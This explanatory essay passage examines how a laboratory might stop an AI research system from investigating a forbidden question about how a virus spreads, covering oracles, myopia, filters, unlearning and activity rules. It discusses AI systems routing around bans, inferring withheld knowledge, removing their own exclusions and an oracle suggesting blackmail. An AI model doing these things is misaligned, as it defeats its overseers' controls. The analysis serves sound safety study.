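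Limiting the oracle's answers to a short list is a very good way to enforce a ban on disclosure. A choice among four names conveys at most two bits, so even if the oracle has learned a great deal about how V spreads, its answer can reveal almost none of it. But a name alone doesn't show the laboratory how the oracle chose it. To enforce a ban on the inquiry itself, someone would have to look at records of the oracle's work, and those records could contain the dangerous findings.

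The oracle names only one design, so a finding that would not change its choice has no value. Counterfactual oracles can give long answers, and Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking them several questions at once and adding up the scores. Adding up scores for many percentages gives some value to nearly every relevant inquiry, as the logarithmic score does.

People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can still bring about the outcome it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The vaccine question may not qualify, since V could evolve to escape whichever design the oracle names. For questions with no obvious standard of success, such as which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random project, then rewarding the oracle according to the difference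 between the two. The laboratory could test the named design against a random one in the same way.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider splitting an answer between two oracles. Suppose any message of up to five bits is safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. Two oracles could each supply half of it. But if nobody can check the first half before asking for the second, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message. They conclude that the best questions break down into small subquestions whose answers someone can check one at a time.

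This advice happens to help with the ban. The laboratory could choose the strains itself, ask "Does design 1 protect against this strain?" for each one, and check each answer in a test. Knowing what makes a strain common would probably help little with these questions, so the system would be under much less pressure to investigate spread. But this benefit comes from changing the question, so it would also apply to a system that isn't an oracle. Someone else would still have to predict which strains will circulate.

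### Systems that care only about the current question

Here, a system is myopic if it optimizes only for its reward on the current question. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider myopia crucial for the low-bandwidth oracle. Without it, an oracle might give a series of answers that are individually safe but together lead to its release.

Myopia, unlike a limit on answers, directly changes which inquiries are worth making. Suppose a long study of how V spreads would take time from other work and reduce the system's expected reward on the current question by 0.10. The findings would add 0.04 on this question and on each of the next four. The study is worthwhile for a system that counts all five questions, since it gains 0.20 and loses 0.10. A myopic system counts only the current question, so the study would reduce its expected reward by a net 0.06.

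Myopia thus removes the incentive to build up general knowledge of V for later use. This helps because such knowledge could be broader and more dangerous than anything the current question needs. But a myopic system has as much reason as any other to make an inquiry that increases its immediate reward.

A system whose goal is limited to the current question can still have a long time horizon. A research question can take months, and extra computing power gained in the first week could be very useful for the remaining work. Even a single question gives the Riemann system a reason to acquire the solar system's resources. If the laboratory lets the system keep notes between questions, a finding about how to spread can also remain available for later questions, even though the system gave no weight to that later use.

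### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hopes to avoid agents altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The researchers say such a system could help design experiments without agents trained by reinforcement learning.

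*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central component, the Predictor, more formally. Its training data is a fixed collection of statements that separates direct observations from things people have said. If someone writes in an article that strain 3 spreads quickly, the data records that this author made this claim on this date, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. Training moves the Predictor's estimates towards the probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would hold after seeing the data. The consequences of people using its answers never affect its training, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance.

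For difficult queries, a second trained component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that might help. The Predictor estimates how likely these are to be true and averages over them. A proof sketch can similarly help someone judge whether a conjecture is true. The scaffold, ordinary program code around the Predictor, supplies whatever agency the system needs, and a guardrail checks actions and answers before they go out.

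The Predictor's design changes the incentives more than either of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs does. Their oracles still earn a reward for a correct answer, so an oracle that could gather data would have a reason to do so. The Predictor does not choose what data to gather, and it receives no reward for answers it gives after training. If the laboratory asks about vaccine designs, the Predictor has no incentive to look for more data on V.

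It may not need more data, however. Learning which changes help V spread would help the Predictor explain why some past strains became common and others died out. Training for accuracy therefore favours the forbidden knowledge whenever the data contains enough clues. The Explainer may also propose that a certain change helps V spread, because intermediate statements of this kind improve forecasts of future strains. The system can show these statements to the user as an explanation, so an innocent question about vaccines might produce a forbidden finding along with the answer.

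Someone could also ask the Predictor about spread directly. The 2026 paper does not claim to prevent people from deliberately misusing an honest Predictor, but the guardrail might withhold such an answer. It blocks an answer if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a threshold. For instance, raising the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 increases the natural log-odds by about 2.3, so the guardrail would block the answer if the threshold were 1.

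Such a check suits a ban on disclosing how V spreads, but it comes too late for a ban on investigating this if the Explainer and the Predictor have already worked it out. It is also based on an action's expected harm, while the laboratory's rule excludes all investigations into spread, even harmless ones.

An oracle that has only existing records of V can't run a forbidden experiment, though it may be able to reason its way to the same result. An oracle that chooses experiments can do both. Restricting an oracle to fixed data therefore removes the risk of a laboratory accident but not the risk that someone misuses the result.

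A Scientist AI could also help choose experiments if its scaffold used the Predictor's probabilities to rank them. A natural method is to estimate how much each experiment would reduce the uncertainty about the answer and pick the one that would reduce it most. If a permitted test would reduce it by 0.1 bits and an experiment on spread by 0.2, the scaffold would choose the experiment on spread. This would happen even though no part of the system has a drive to investigate anything, because the value of the information is the same as it would be for an agent.

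The laboratory gains a place to intervene, because it can read the code that ranks the experiments and remove the forbidden ones before the ranking starts. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which an agentic scaffold proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. It argues that this arrangement should work alongside independent verification and operational controls. That seems right for the vaccine case too, since forecasting consequences does not by itself enforce a rule.

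So far the case for the Predictor is largely theoretical. The 2026 paper specifies what sorting the statements must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Its main proof concerns the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous even behind the guardrail, for example because it consistently underestimates harm. A Predictor could accurately work out how V spreads without being dangerous in this sense.

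### Whether hard questions require goal-directed search

These designs would be of limited use if answering a hard scientific question required pursuing goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known defender of a view like this. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* explains his position through a fictionalised conversation with John Wentworth, who later wrote more hopefully about instrumental goals.

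In the conversation, Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He says that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that are bad for people. An oracle that only writes down a plan still has to search this list, so the danger comes from the search, whether or not the oracle can act. *Oracle AI* reports another argument, that even an oracle that only forms beliefs has goals, because selecting correct beliefs is itself a kind of goal-directed optimisation.

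Counting plans does not reliably predict what a search will find. Thorstad's objection to counting rewards applies here too, because a particular search may never return a kind of plan that is very common on the list. The argument also fits some oracles better than others. An oracle that must choose between four vaccine designs cannot recommend a plan for acquiring resources, though it may still search over what to investigate.

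Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, concentrate on that search. They worked at MIRI but say that the views are their own. They discuss projects on the scale of curing cancer, where only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of actions would succeed. Nobody can write out the right sequence in advance, so people have to specify the outcome and leave the system to find the steps. The obstacles are new and varied, and the system has to learn facts and skills along the way. Barnett and Gillen conclude that a system that gets past all these obstacles will be well described as taking actions to achieve an outcome.

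They grant that a system writing fairly simple code can be both useful and safe, but it lacks skills such as designing novel experiments, so it cannot dramatically speed up research. They also say that a safe and powerful system is possible in principle but unlikely with current methods.

The argument is fairly convincing for long projects that depend on the system's own choices. If an experiment fails and the system has to find another way to the answer, it must compare the alternatives by where they are likely to lead. But some difficult questions don't require that kind of comparison. Choosing among four existing vaccine designs might require only a very good forecast from available data, whereas inventing a design that protects against future strains is much closer to the projects Barnett and Gillen describe.

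One commenter on the Wentworth conversation, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, asks whether the argument about plans still works if "cure cancer" is replaced with other tasks. It clearly fails for beating a grandmaster at chess. He guesses that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but accepts for the sake of argument that it works for taking over the galaxy. He then asks why curing cancer should count as one of the dangerous tasks. Humans need a lot of agency to do such research, but they are also poorly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking. A less agentic system might outdo them at science, as chess programs have at chess.

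He grants that a highly agentic system would do these tasks better, but argues that so much agency isn't necessary to do them very well, and that what matters is how agentic the first capable systems will be. This is a useful correction to arguments about ideal agents. However, an answer reward favours whatever works better, so developers who keep training after the first success may lose the benefit of a less agentic system.

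Another commenter replies that chess programs work as intended because programmers can describe their whole search space, which contains only legal moves. A further comment describes an oracle without this limit that has to recommend the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. It recommends asking him how his trip to Madrid went. He realises that the oracle's user knows about his affair, and loses on purpose.

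The laboratory can restrict experiments the way the chess program restricts moves, by giving the system a list of permitted experiments and making sure that the equipment will run nothing else. But there is no comparable list of permitted thoughts. A system that reasons freely about V can combine permitted facts in ways that nobody anticipated, and may reach a forbidden conclusion by doing so.

Staying inside a domain is also less reassuring when the forbidden inquiry belongs to that domain. A chess program doesn't blackmail its opponent, but it will examine any legal line of play that its search rates as promising. A vaccine system whose reasoning never involved money, computers or its own survival could still investigate how V spreads, because that is virology. Ngo's argument is about whether a system can do science without becoming a threat to humanity. Even if he is right, such a system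 could still pursue the inquiry that the laboratory has forbidden.

Another hope is that an oracle could address the subquestion "What do I not know?" without ever addressing "How could I get more computing power?" The two do seem different, because a system with fixed computing power throughout training and no way to obtain more can increase its reward a good deal by noticing gaps in its knowledge, but not by thinking about how to get more computing power.

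A system that plans its research has to judge what it can finish in the time available. If it finds that a calculation needs ten hours and it has only five, it has nearly worked out that a computer twice as fast would solve the problem. Training it to notice the first fact and never the second would be difficult, but keeping it from acting on the second looks easier, since the laboratory can refuse to provide more computing power.

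Separating the two questions would not help much with the ban on studying spread, even if it worked perfectly. It would stop the oracle from looking for ways to get more computers, which the laboratory may want. But if the oracle asked itself what it didn't know about future strains, one correct answer would still be "which changes make V spread more easily".

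## How a ban on subquestions could be defined

The laboratory can state its ban in one sentence, but it must also decide whether the ban covers the forbidden question when the system meets it in other words, in parts, or as a by-product of permitted work. It could define the ban in four ways, each of which gets some cases badly wrong: by topics and wordings, by what a question means, by how much the system learns about the forbidden matter, or by what the system does, such as running experiments and opening datasets.

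### Topics and wordings

The simplest way to define the ban is to list forbidden terms. The laboratory lists "spread", "contagious", "transmissibility" and some related terms, and a program rejects any query that mentions one of them together with V. The check takes almost no computation, and two people who apply the list will agree on which queries it forbids.

Developers have used such lists on a large scale to clean training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used one so that language models would learn little about biology that someone could misuse. Their list flagged any document with at least two listed terms, and on its own it removed 9.36 per cent of the documents from the last stage of training. A classifier then judged the flagged documents and cleared nearly half, which lowered the figure to 4.96 per cent. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter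 that caught 98 per cent of the unwanted material, but only 44 per cent of what it removed was unwanted. Part of the problem, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), is that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

The laboratory's list would make the same mistake with a paper on how vaccination slows the spread of V, which the system should read. It would also let through the query "Which strains of V have displaced their rivals, and what do those strains have in common?" That query is more or less the forbidden inquiry, but it contains none of the listed words.

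Unlike documents on the web, a system under pressure adapts to the filter. It keeps looking for whatever improves its answer, and if the list blocks one query, the next best is often a similar one. Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official schedule, it starts to research a new one. Later it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then an advertising campaign for voluntary use.

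The entry gives three conditions for the problem: the system is searching for something that meets a criterion, the domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbours of the blocked option, and the designers cannot specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses does not meet the second condition, because one can ban the centre square and be sure that no other square serves the same purpose. Questions about a virus are much more like the drugs example.

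Arbital therefore recommends a list of permitted strategies over a list of forbidden ones. The laboratory could permit only questions of the form "Does design 1 protect against strain 3?", but the system would then no longer generate its own questions. A commenter, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, largely agrees with the argument but doubts that it will matter. He thinks "maximise X, but rule out some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty" is such a hopeless design that reasonable people won't build it. He may be right about goals like human happiness, but a reward for answers combined with a list of banned words has exactly this form, and a busy laboratory could easily build such a system.

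### Meaning

A definition by meaning would treat two wordings of the same question alike. The best-known account of when two wordings express the same question comes from the philosophers Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof (*Partitioning Logical Space*, lecture notes, 1990). On their account, a question divides the possibilities into groups, and two possibilities belong to the same group if the question has the same complete answer in both.

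Suppose that strains 3 and 4 of V are identical except that one of them carries a certain change, C. They have had the same opportunities to spread, and one of them is gaining ground on the other. The laboratory doesn't know which strain is gaining or which one carries C, which leaves four possibilities:

| Possibility | Which strain is gaining? | Which strain carries C? | Does C help V spread? |
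|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strain 3 | Strain 3 | Yes |
| 2 | Strain 3 | Strain 4 | No |
| 3 | Strain 4 | Strain 3 | No |
| 4 | Strain 4 | Strain 4 | Yes |

The forbidden question, "Does C help V spread?", puts possibilities 1 and 4 in one group and 2 and 3 in the other. "Is the strain that carries C the one that is gaining?" divides them the same way. On this account the two are the same question, so a ban defined by meaning covers the second wording too, although a word list would probably miss it.

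One question contains another if each of the first question's groups of possibilities lies inside one of the second's. "Which strain is gaining, and which one carries C?" puts each possibility in its own group, so any complete answer settles whether C helps. According to *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically*, Groenendijk and Stokhof define entailment between questions through such groupings. So someone can check Roberts's relation between a question and its subquestion against a table.

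Philosophers have used similar divisions to say what a statement is about. David Lewis treated a subject as a way of grouping possible worlds, with two worlds in the same group if they are alike with respect to that subject. A statement is wholly about a subject if its truth never varies within a group. Stephen Yablo's later account starts from the different ways a statement can be true or false, and lets the groups overlap.

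Overlap matters for a question such as "What is one change that would help V spread?" If C and another change, D, would both help, then either is a good answer, and the possibilities in which C helps overlap with those in which D does. *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions* (Ciardelli, 2017) defends a theory that identifies a question's meaning with what it takes to resolve it. The theory is meant to keep the elegance of the partition theory while covering more kinds of question. The laboratory needs this extra coverage because it would mind the discovery of a single helpful change about as much as the discovery of a complete list. The ban therefore has to cover partial answers to the forbidden question as well.

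The real gap is elsewhere in the table. "Which strain is gaining?" doesn't contain the forbidden question. If the answer is strain 3, possibilities 1 and 2 remain, and C helps in one of them but not in the other. "Which strain carries C?" doesn't contain it either. Both questions are innocent and useful for choosing a vaccine, but the two answers together leave one possibility and settle whether C helps. A system could ask only permitted questions and still find out what the ban was meant to keep from it. (A laboratory that had switched to a list of permitted questions would have the same hole if both were on the list.)

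The laboratory could close the gap by forbidding any set of questions whose answers together settle the forbidden question. Whether a question is forbidden would then depend on which answers the system already has. If two questions together settle the forbidden one, the system could start with either, but the other would become forbidden once it had the first answer.

Research on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model, has run into the same choice. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, count a fact as deeply unlearned only if nobody could deduce it from the facts the model retains. Their test uses 400 facts about family relationships among 100 fictitious people, and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. Removing the fact that Camila is Wyatt's mother isn't enough if the model retains two other facts,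 who Wyatt's father is and that Camila is married to him. Removing either of those as well would block this particular deduction. For more than half of the facts, their algorithm found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts to remove. Logic alone doesn't determine which set to choose, so the laboratory would have to decide which permitted question it could most easily do without.

The account also depends on which possibilities one counts. Strain 3 might be gaining because it happened to reach a crowded city first. If the table included such possibilities, "Does C help V spread?" and "Is the strain that carries C the one that is gaining?" would divide it differently, and the two permitted answers would no longer settle whether C helps. An expert who can rule out such explanations has fewer possibilities left, so a question can be forbidden for the expert even if it is permitted for a beginner.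 The two answers could still make it very likely to the beginner that C helps, but a definition by meaning doesn't count evidence that falls short of settling the question.

### Information gained

A stricter rule covers such evidence, by requiring that the system end up knowing no more about the forbidden matter than it did at the start. Let S be the forbidden matter, here whether C helps V spread, and let W be everything the system has learned by the end of the task. In the notation used for the value of an inquiry, the rule is

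*H(S|W) = H(S)*

so the uncertainty about S must be the same after the work as before it. In the table, as in the exclusive-or case, either fact alone reveals nothing, so the system may learn which strain is gaining or which one carries C, but not both.

This rule is hard to obey because almost everything useful about V is at least slightly correlated with how V spreads. Suppose the system already knows that strain 3 carries C, and starts with even odds on whether C helps. If C helps, strain 3 has an 80 per cent chance of gaining ground, and if not, a 20 per cent chance. The system then sees in surveillance data that strain 3 is gaining. The chance that C helps rises to 80 per cent, and the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.72, which breaks the rule. To obey it, the laboratory would have to stop the system from finding out which strains are circulating, and no one can sensibly choose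 a vaccine without knowing that.

The answer to the fixed question can also break the rule. The value of a forbidden finding in bits, I(A;F|P), is symmetric, so the answer gives exactly as much information about the finding as the finding gives about the answer. If the forbidden inquiry would have improved the forecast, even a system that became certain of the right answer by permitted means would learn something about spread. The strict rule is therefore compatible with a full answer only if the forbidden finding had zero value, in which case there was no pressure to break the ban.

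As a compromise, the laboratory could set a threshold, allowing the system to learn up to a tenth of a bit about S. But if the threshold applies to each inquiry separately, small amounts add up. A clue that points the right way 60 per cent of the time provides only about 0.03 bits, but someone who collects 101 independent clues of that quality and goes with the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If the threshold applies to the total, the system will eventually use up its allowance, perhaps on surveillance data in the first week, and after that it can't safely look at anything.

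A measure in bits is also an average. An inquiry with a 1 per cent chance of revealing a ten-bit secret completely, and a 99 per cent chance of revealing nothing, reveals a tenth of a bit on average, the same as an inquiry that is certain to reveal a trivial hint. The laboratory would hardly regard the two as equally safe, but they fall on the same side of any threshold set in bits. Applying either version of the rule also requires an estimate of what the system knew before and after the inquiry, which nobody can measure exactly in a large model.

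### Totals that reveal one person's entry

People who publish statistics have worked on this problem since the 1970s. A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as the average salary in a department, and is supposed to keep each person's entry private. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer) explains that this is difficult because even innocuous statistics contain small traces of the data behind them, and someone who correlates enough of them can infer an individual's entry.

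InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* gives an example. A user who knows that a student called Baker is a woman studying electrical engineering asks the database how many women study the subject, and it returns 1. The user then asks for the sum of their grade averages, and it returns 2.5. Neither question mentions Baker, but the two replies together reveal her grade average.

The manager might respond by refusing questions about groups of fewer than five people. In an invented example, the department has 20 students. The user asks for the sum of all 20 grade averages, which is 60.5, and the sum for the 19 men, which is 58. Both groups are large enough to be allowed, and the difference is Baker's average, 2.5. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) studied such attacks in *The Tracker*. The user adds other people's records to a small group to get past the limit, then subtracts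 them.

According to ACM Queue, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that a surprisingly small number of random queries can be enough to reconstruct confidential data, so an attacker doesn't have to choose the questions cleverly. The vaccine system can therefore reach a forbidden finding without anyone looking for it. If it asks a great many permitted questions about V, the answers may together imply how V spreads, even if none of the questions was meant to find that out.

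The standard remedy is to add random noise to the data or to the replies. The noise makes both reconstruction and the legitimate statistics less accurate, so the manager has to find an amount that protects individuals but leaves the totals usable. This works best when there are many people and no single entry affects a total much. In the vaccine case, the secret is more closely tied to what the laboratory wants to know, so noise that hides which changes help V spread will probably also make the forecast of which strains will circulate less accurate.

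The manager of a database also has the advantage that every question must go through the database. The laboratory can record the system's searches, but the system also draws on its training data and its own reasoning, both of which it can use without submitting a query.

### Keeping a system from modelling something

The definition by information concerns what a system ends up knowing, so the direct way to satisfy it would be to build a system that can't know the forbidden information. Yudkowsky (2015) named this idea in *Epistemic exclusion*. An epistemic exclusion is a hypothetical limit that keeps an AI from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or allows it only a restricted kind of model of that part. For the limit to survive the system's reflection on itself, the system must also not want to model that part. His main example is an AI that doesn't model human minds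 in detail, which would make it harder for the AI to manipulate its programmers.

The difficulty, he thinks, is that most facts are linked to many others. He asks how one would build an AI that is very good at predicting everything except what is in your basement. The contents affect your electricity bill, the noises at night and what you carry down the stairs. He suspects that an AI that has to predict all of these accurately would construct something that isn't technically a model of the basement but serves the same purpose.

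In the vaccine system, the stand-in might be a number labelled "forecast weight" for each strain. Training for accuracy would raise the weight of strains with changes that help V spread, because those strains turn up more often. Although no part of the system would be labelled "spread", anyone could work out the forbidden answer by comparing the weights of strains with and without C. The system could also use that answer without stating it.

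His second example is a really good mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is a prime number. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so anyone who knows casting out nines, an old checking method, can see that 9 divides it. The mathematician would have to forget the method whenever 333 came up and be careful when multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1. The other definitions fit this case poorly. Since 333 has the same factors in every possibility, the question "Is 333 prime?" doesn't divide the possibilities, and every question contains it trivially. Learning the answer also gives zero bits of information, as with any other mathematical fact.

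Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that would be stable in this sense, but he conceded that perfection may be unnecessary. Most practical exclusions have some purpose, which may not require the system to know nothing about the excluded part while predicting everything else as well as possible. Enough ignorance to serve the purpose seems the right standard for the laboratory, which wants to avoid giving anyone a recipe and can probably tolerate a system with a vague idea that strains carrying C tend to do well.

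### Inferring what developers left out

The simplest partial exclusion is to remove the forbidden facts from the training data. Whether this works depends on how well a model can infer them from what remains. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by further training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337", which was Paris. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance revealed much about the city's identity. They then asked the model which city it was, without showing it the distances again or letting it reason in writing. Averaged over five hidden cities, the model named the right city 56 per cent of the time. It could often also identify a typical local food.

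In other tasks, the model had to infer a mathematical function from examples of its outputs, or a coin's bias from individual flips. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. But the ability was unreliable, and models failed on some fairly simple functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of that time were unlikely to be able to do this with dangerous knowledge, which would require much more complex inferences from messier data.

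The result is a problem for any definition that bans carrying out an inquiry. The model makes the inference during training, without any identifiable query, experiment or written step. A model that acquires the forbidden finding this way has not conducted a forbidden inquiry in any ordinary sense, so only a ban on possessing or disclosing the finding would apply.

Later work has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can describe the behaviour that developers are training them to display, and its own experiments concern models that use facts from earlier training to explain what they meet in later training. However, O'Brien and colleagues provide some evidence that withholding works. Their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models did poorly on a test of the withheld biology, so they evidently hadn't rebuilt much of it from the general biology that remained.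 Those models are small, and a filter that removes too much also removes many of the hints, so a large model with a lighter filter might rebuild more. The filtered models could still use the dangerous knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Developers of a research system that can search would therefore have to control what it reads as well as what it is trained on.

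Removing knowledge from a finished model shows the cost more precisely. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, worked with facts about characters in Harry Potter. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly. For each of 100 such facts, the researchers searched the model for chains of other facts that would support it, and then compared three ways of removing it. They scored how far each method had broken the chains, from 0 to 1, and for what share of neighbouring facts the model still gave the same answer as before. These are the results for one unlearning method:

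| What the researchers removed | Chains broken, Gemma (31 billion parameters) | Neighbouring facts unchanged, Gemma | Chains broken, Qwen (27 billion) | Neighbouring facts unchanged, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target facts | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| The targets and every supporting fact found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| The targets and a minimal set that cuts every chain found | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

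With Gemma, the thorough version broke nearly every chain but left only about a fifth of the neighbouring facts unchanged. The third approach treats the supporting facts as a network and looks for the set of links to cut with the lowest total weight, where a link weighs more if the model is more confident of it. This is a good compromise for Qwen, but for Gemma it leaves much of the support in place. It can cut only the chains that the search found, and the search found none for 4 to 7 per cent of the targets. The results got worse as the researchers tried to remove more facts. Going from 50 to 200 targets lowered the average score for broken chains from 0.99 to 0.73 with Qwen. A ban on a whole subject like the spread of V would presumably cover far more than 200 facts.

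*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearned models on harmless questions that share keywords with the removed material. The models gave extremely poor answers, often gibberish, to 75.2 per cent of these questions, although the original model could answer them. (The paper's higher figure of 98.7 per cent comes from questions that another model had learned to pick because they caused failures, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use.) Much of what a vaccine system needs to know about V would likewise share keywords with the excluded subject.

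### Whether an exclusion lasts

A partial exclusion is only useful while it stays in place. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a system able to improve itself would remove it. The essay discusses an unusual exclusion, which it attributes to Yudkowsky, that would prevent an early superintelligence from thinking about distant superintelligences because reasoning about them might let them influence it. In the essay's scenario, the system notices an odd block whenever it tries to think about them. The block looks like a well-meant precaution by its creators, but a hostile superintelligence that had already gained influence over the system could have placed the same block there, and the system can't rule this out without looking. It therefore removes the block out of loyalty to its real creators.

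This is a single scenario, and there are obvious objections to generalising from it. The argument relies on the excluded subject being a possible source of tampering, whereas nothing about the spread of V would make a system suspect that an enemy had installed its ignorance. The laboratory could also tell the system about the exclusion and the reason for it. However, a vaccine system would have a more ordinary motive to overcome the exclusion, because an answer reward favours fixing forecasting errors. If the system can modify itself and looks for the cause of those errors, it will find them concentrated around the excluded subject.

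Present models don't usually rewrite themselves, but people retrain them, which tests an exclusion in a similar way. Retraining tends to quickly reverse unlearning that was applied after the original training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the withheld subject, more than ten times as many as the best methods applied after training could withstand. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also actively suppressed medical knowledge during the original training. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. So exclusions can be made much more durable, at least in small models and against retraining. These experiments don't test what a system would do if it could find and remove the exclusion on its own initiative.

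### Activities

Rules for human researchers mostly avoid these problems because they regulate what people do. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a pathogen more transmissible, that should be reviewed before anyone starts them or publishes the results. In 2012, the US government adopted an oversight policy that combined a similar list of seven effects with a list of 15 agents and toxins, so reviewers could begin with two fairly simple checks.

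Since nobody knows the result of an experiment beforehand, the 2012 policy was based on what one could "reasonably anticipate" from the research. Under a 2024 successor, this means that experts in the field would expect the outcome with non-trivial likelihood. They needn't be confident of it, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. Researchers therefore don't have to prove that nothing dangerous could ever emerge, and a result that was honestly unexpected doesn't make the original experiment a violation. The 2026 US policy closes part of that gap by also covering research that achieves a prohibited outcome.

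For the vaccine system, an activity rule might prohibit all experiments that alter V, any dataset compiled to measure how well different strains spread, and any software for estimating this. The laboratory can enforce most of the rule with locks and passwords, without interpreting the system's reasoning. The rule also serves one of the two reasons for such bans very well, which is to prevent laboratory accidents, because these can happen only during laboratory work.

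A ban on listed activities fails when the inquiry consists only of reasoning. Suppose the system has published genetic sequences of past strains and the number of cases each one caused, both of which it needs for the vaccine question. It can compare them and conclude that C helps V spread without running an experiment, opening a forbidden file or using a special tool. The 2026 policy has the same gap. The laboratory could add "comparing sequences with case numbers" to its list, but the permitted forecast probably requires the same comparison. The rule would then have to separate the two by the question behind each, which makes it a definition by meaning again.

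This gap has mattered less for human scientists. A virologist who suspects from reading that a certain change helps a virus spread usually needs an experiment to find out, and reviewers can stop the experiment. The need for an experiment still gives some protection against an AI system, because an untested conclusion is less useful to a would-be attacker than a tested one. This protection weakens as systems get better at drawing correct conclusions from existing data.

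The "reasonably anticipated" standard also depends on reviewers understanding the research at least as well as the people proposing it. If the system can foresee that an ordinary-looking test will reveal which changes help V spread, and the laboratory's experts can't, the test will pass review. The experts could ask the system what it expects the test to show, but to answer honestly, it would have to think about how V spreads, which the ban was supposed to prevent.

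A laboratory that wants a workable ban will probably have to combine definitions. The best place to start is a short list of permitted activities, covering experiments, data and tools, because someone can check compliance from outside. Within those limits, a judge that looks at meaning could review the system's queries and notes, provided that it sees the whole series rather than one query at a time. It would catch "Is the strain that carries C the one that is gaining?" and perhaps the second of two harmless questions that together give the answer. Neither the list nor the judge would catch a conclusion that the system never writes down. How well such a judge works during training and how much longer the permitted route becomes are separate questions.

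## What it costs to answer without the forbidden inquiry

A ban creates little pressure if the best permitted route is nearly as good as the forbidden one. Nobody can say in advance how large that gap is for the vaccine question, because there is no complete list of the permitted ways to forecast strains of V. But logicians have proved how large such a gap can get in mathematics, and researchers have begun to measure what a language model loses when they keep a subject out of its training text.

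### Proofs without lemmas

A lemma is a statement that mathematicians prove so they can use it to prove a theorem. It usually answers an instrumental subquestion, since the theorem can be stated without it. In 1935, the logician Gerhard Gentzen published a system for writing formal proofs in which a single rule, the cut rule, allows the use of lemmas. If one proof establishes a lemma and another derives the theorem from it, the rule combines them into one proof of the theorem.

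Gentzen showed that first-order logic, which covers reasoning with words like "and", "not", "if", "every" and "some", never needs the cut rule. His procedure rewrites a proof step by step, in effect copying the proof of each lemma into the places that use it, until no cuts remain. Every formula in the new proof is part of a formula in the theorem's statement, except that particular terms may replace its variables. If the theorem relies on axioms, they count as part of the statement. So a mathematician who is forbidden to consider intermediate questions from outside the statement can still prove the theorem.

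That route can be extremely long. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, credits Statman and Orevkov with the original result and explains it with an example about counting. A number is reachable if one can get to it from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. The axioms are that 0 is reachable and that if a number is reachable, so is the next one. The theorem is that some large number, such as 65,536, is reachable.

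Without lemmas, the proof has to apply the second axiom 65,536 times. It can't leave out the step from 41 to 42, for example, because everything else it relies on would still be true if the reachable numbers stopped at 41.

A lemma about jumps makes the proof much shorter. Let J(x) be the statement that if any number n is reachable, so is n + 2^x. J(0) is the second axiom, since 2^0 is 1. Two jumps of 2^x make one jump of 2^(x+1), so J(x) implies J(x+1). Sixteen steps prove J(16), and a single jump from 0 then reaches 65,536. In the same way, a second layer of lemmas can cut the sixteen steps to four, and a third can cut the four to two.

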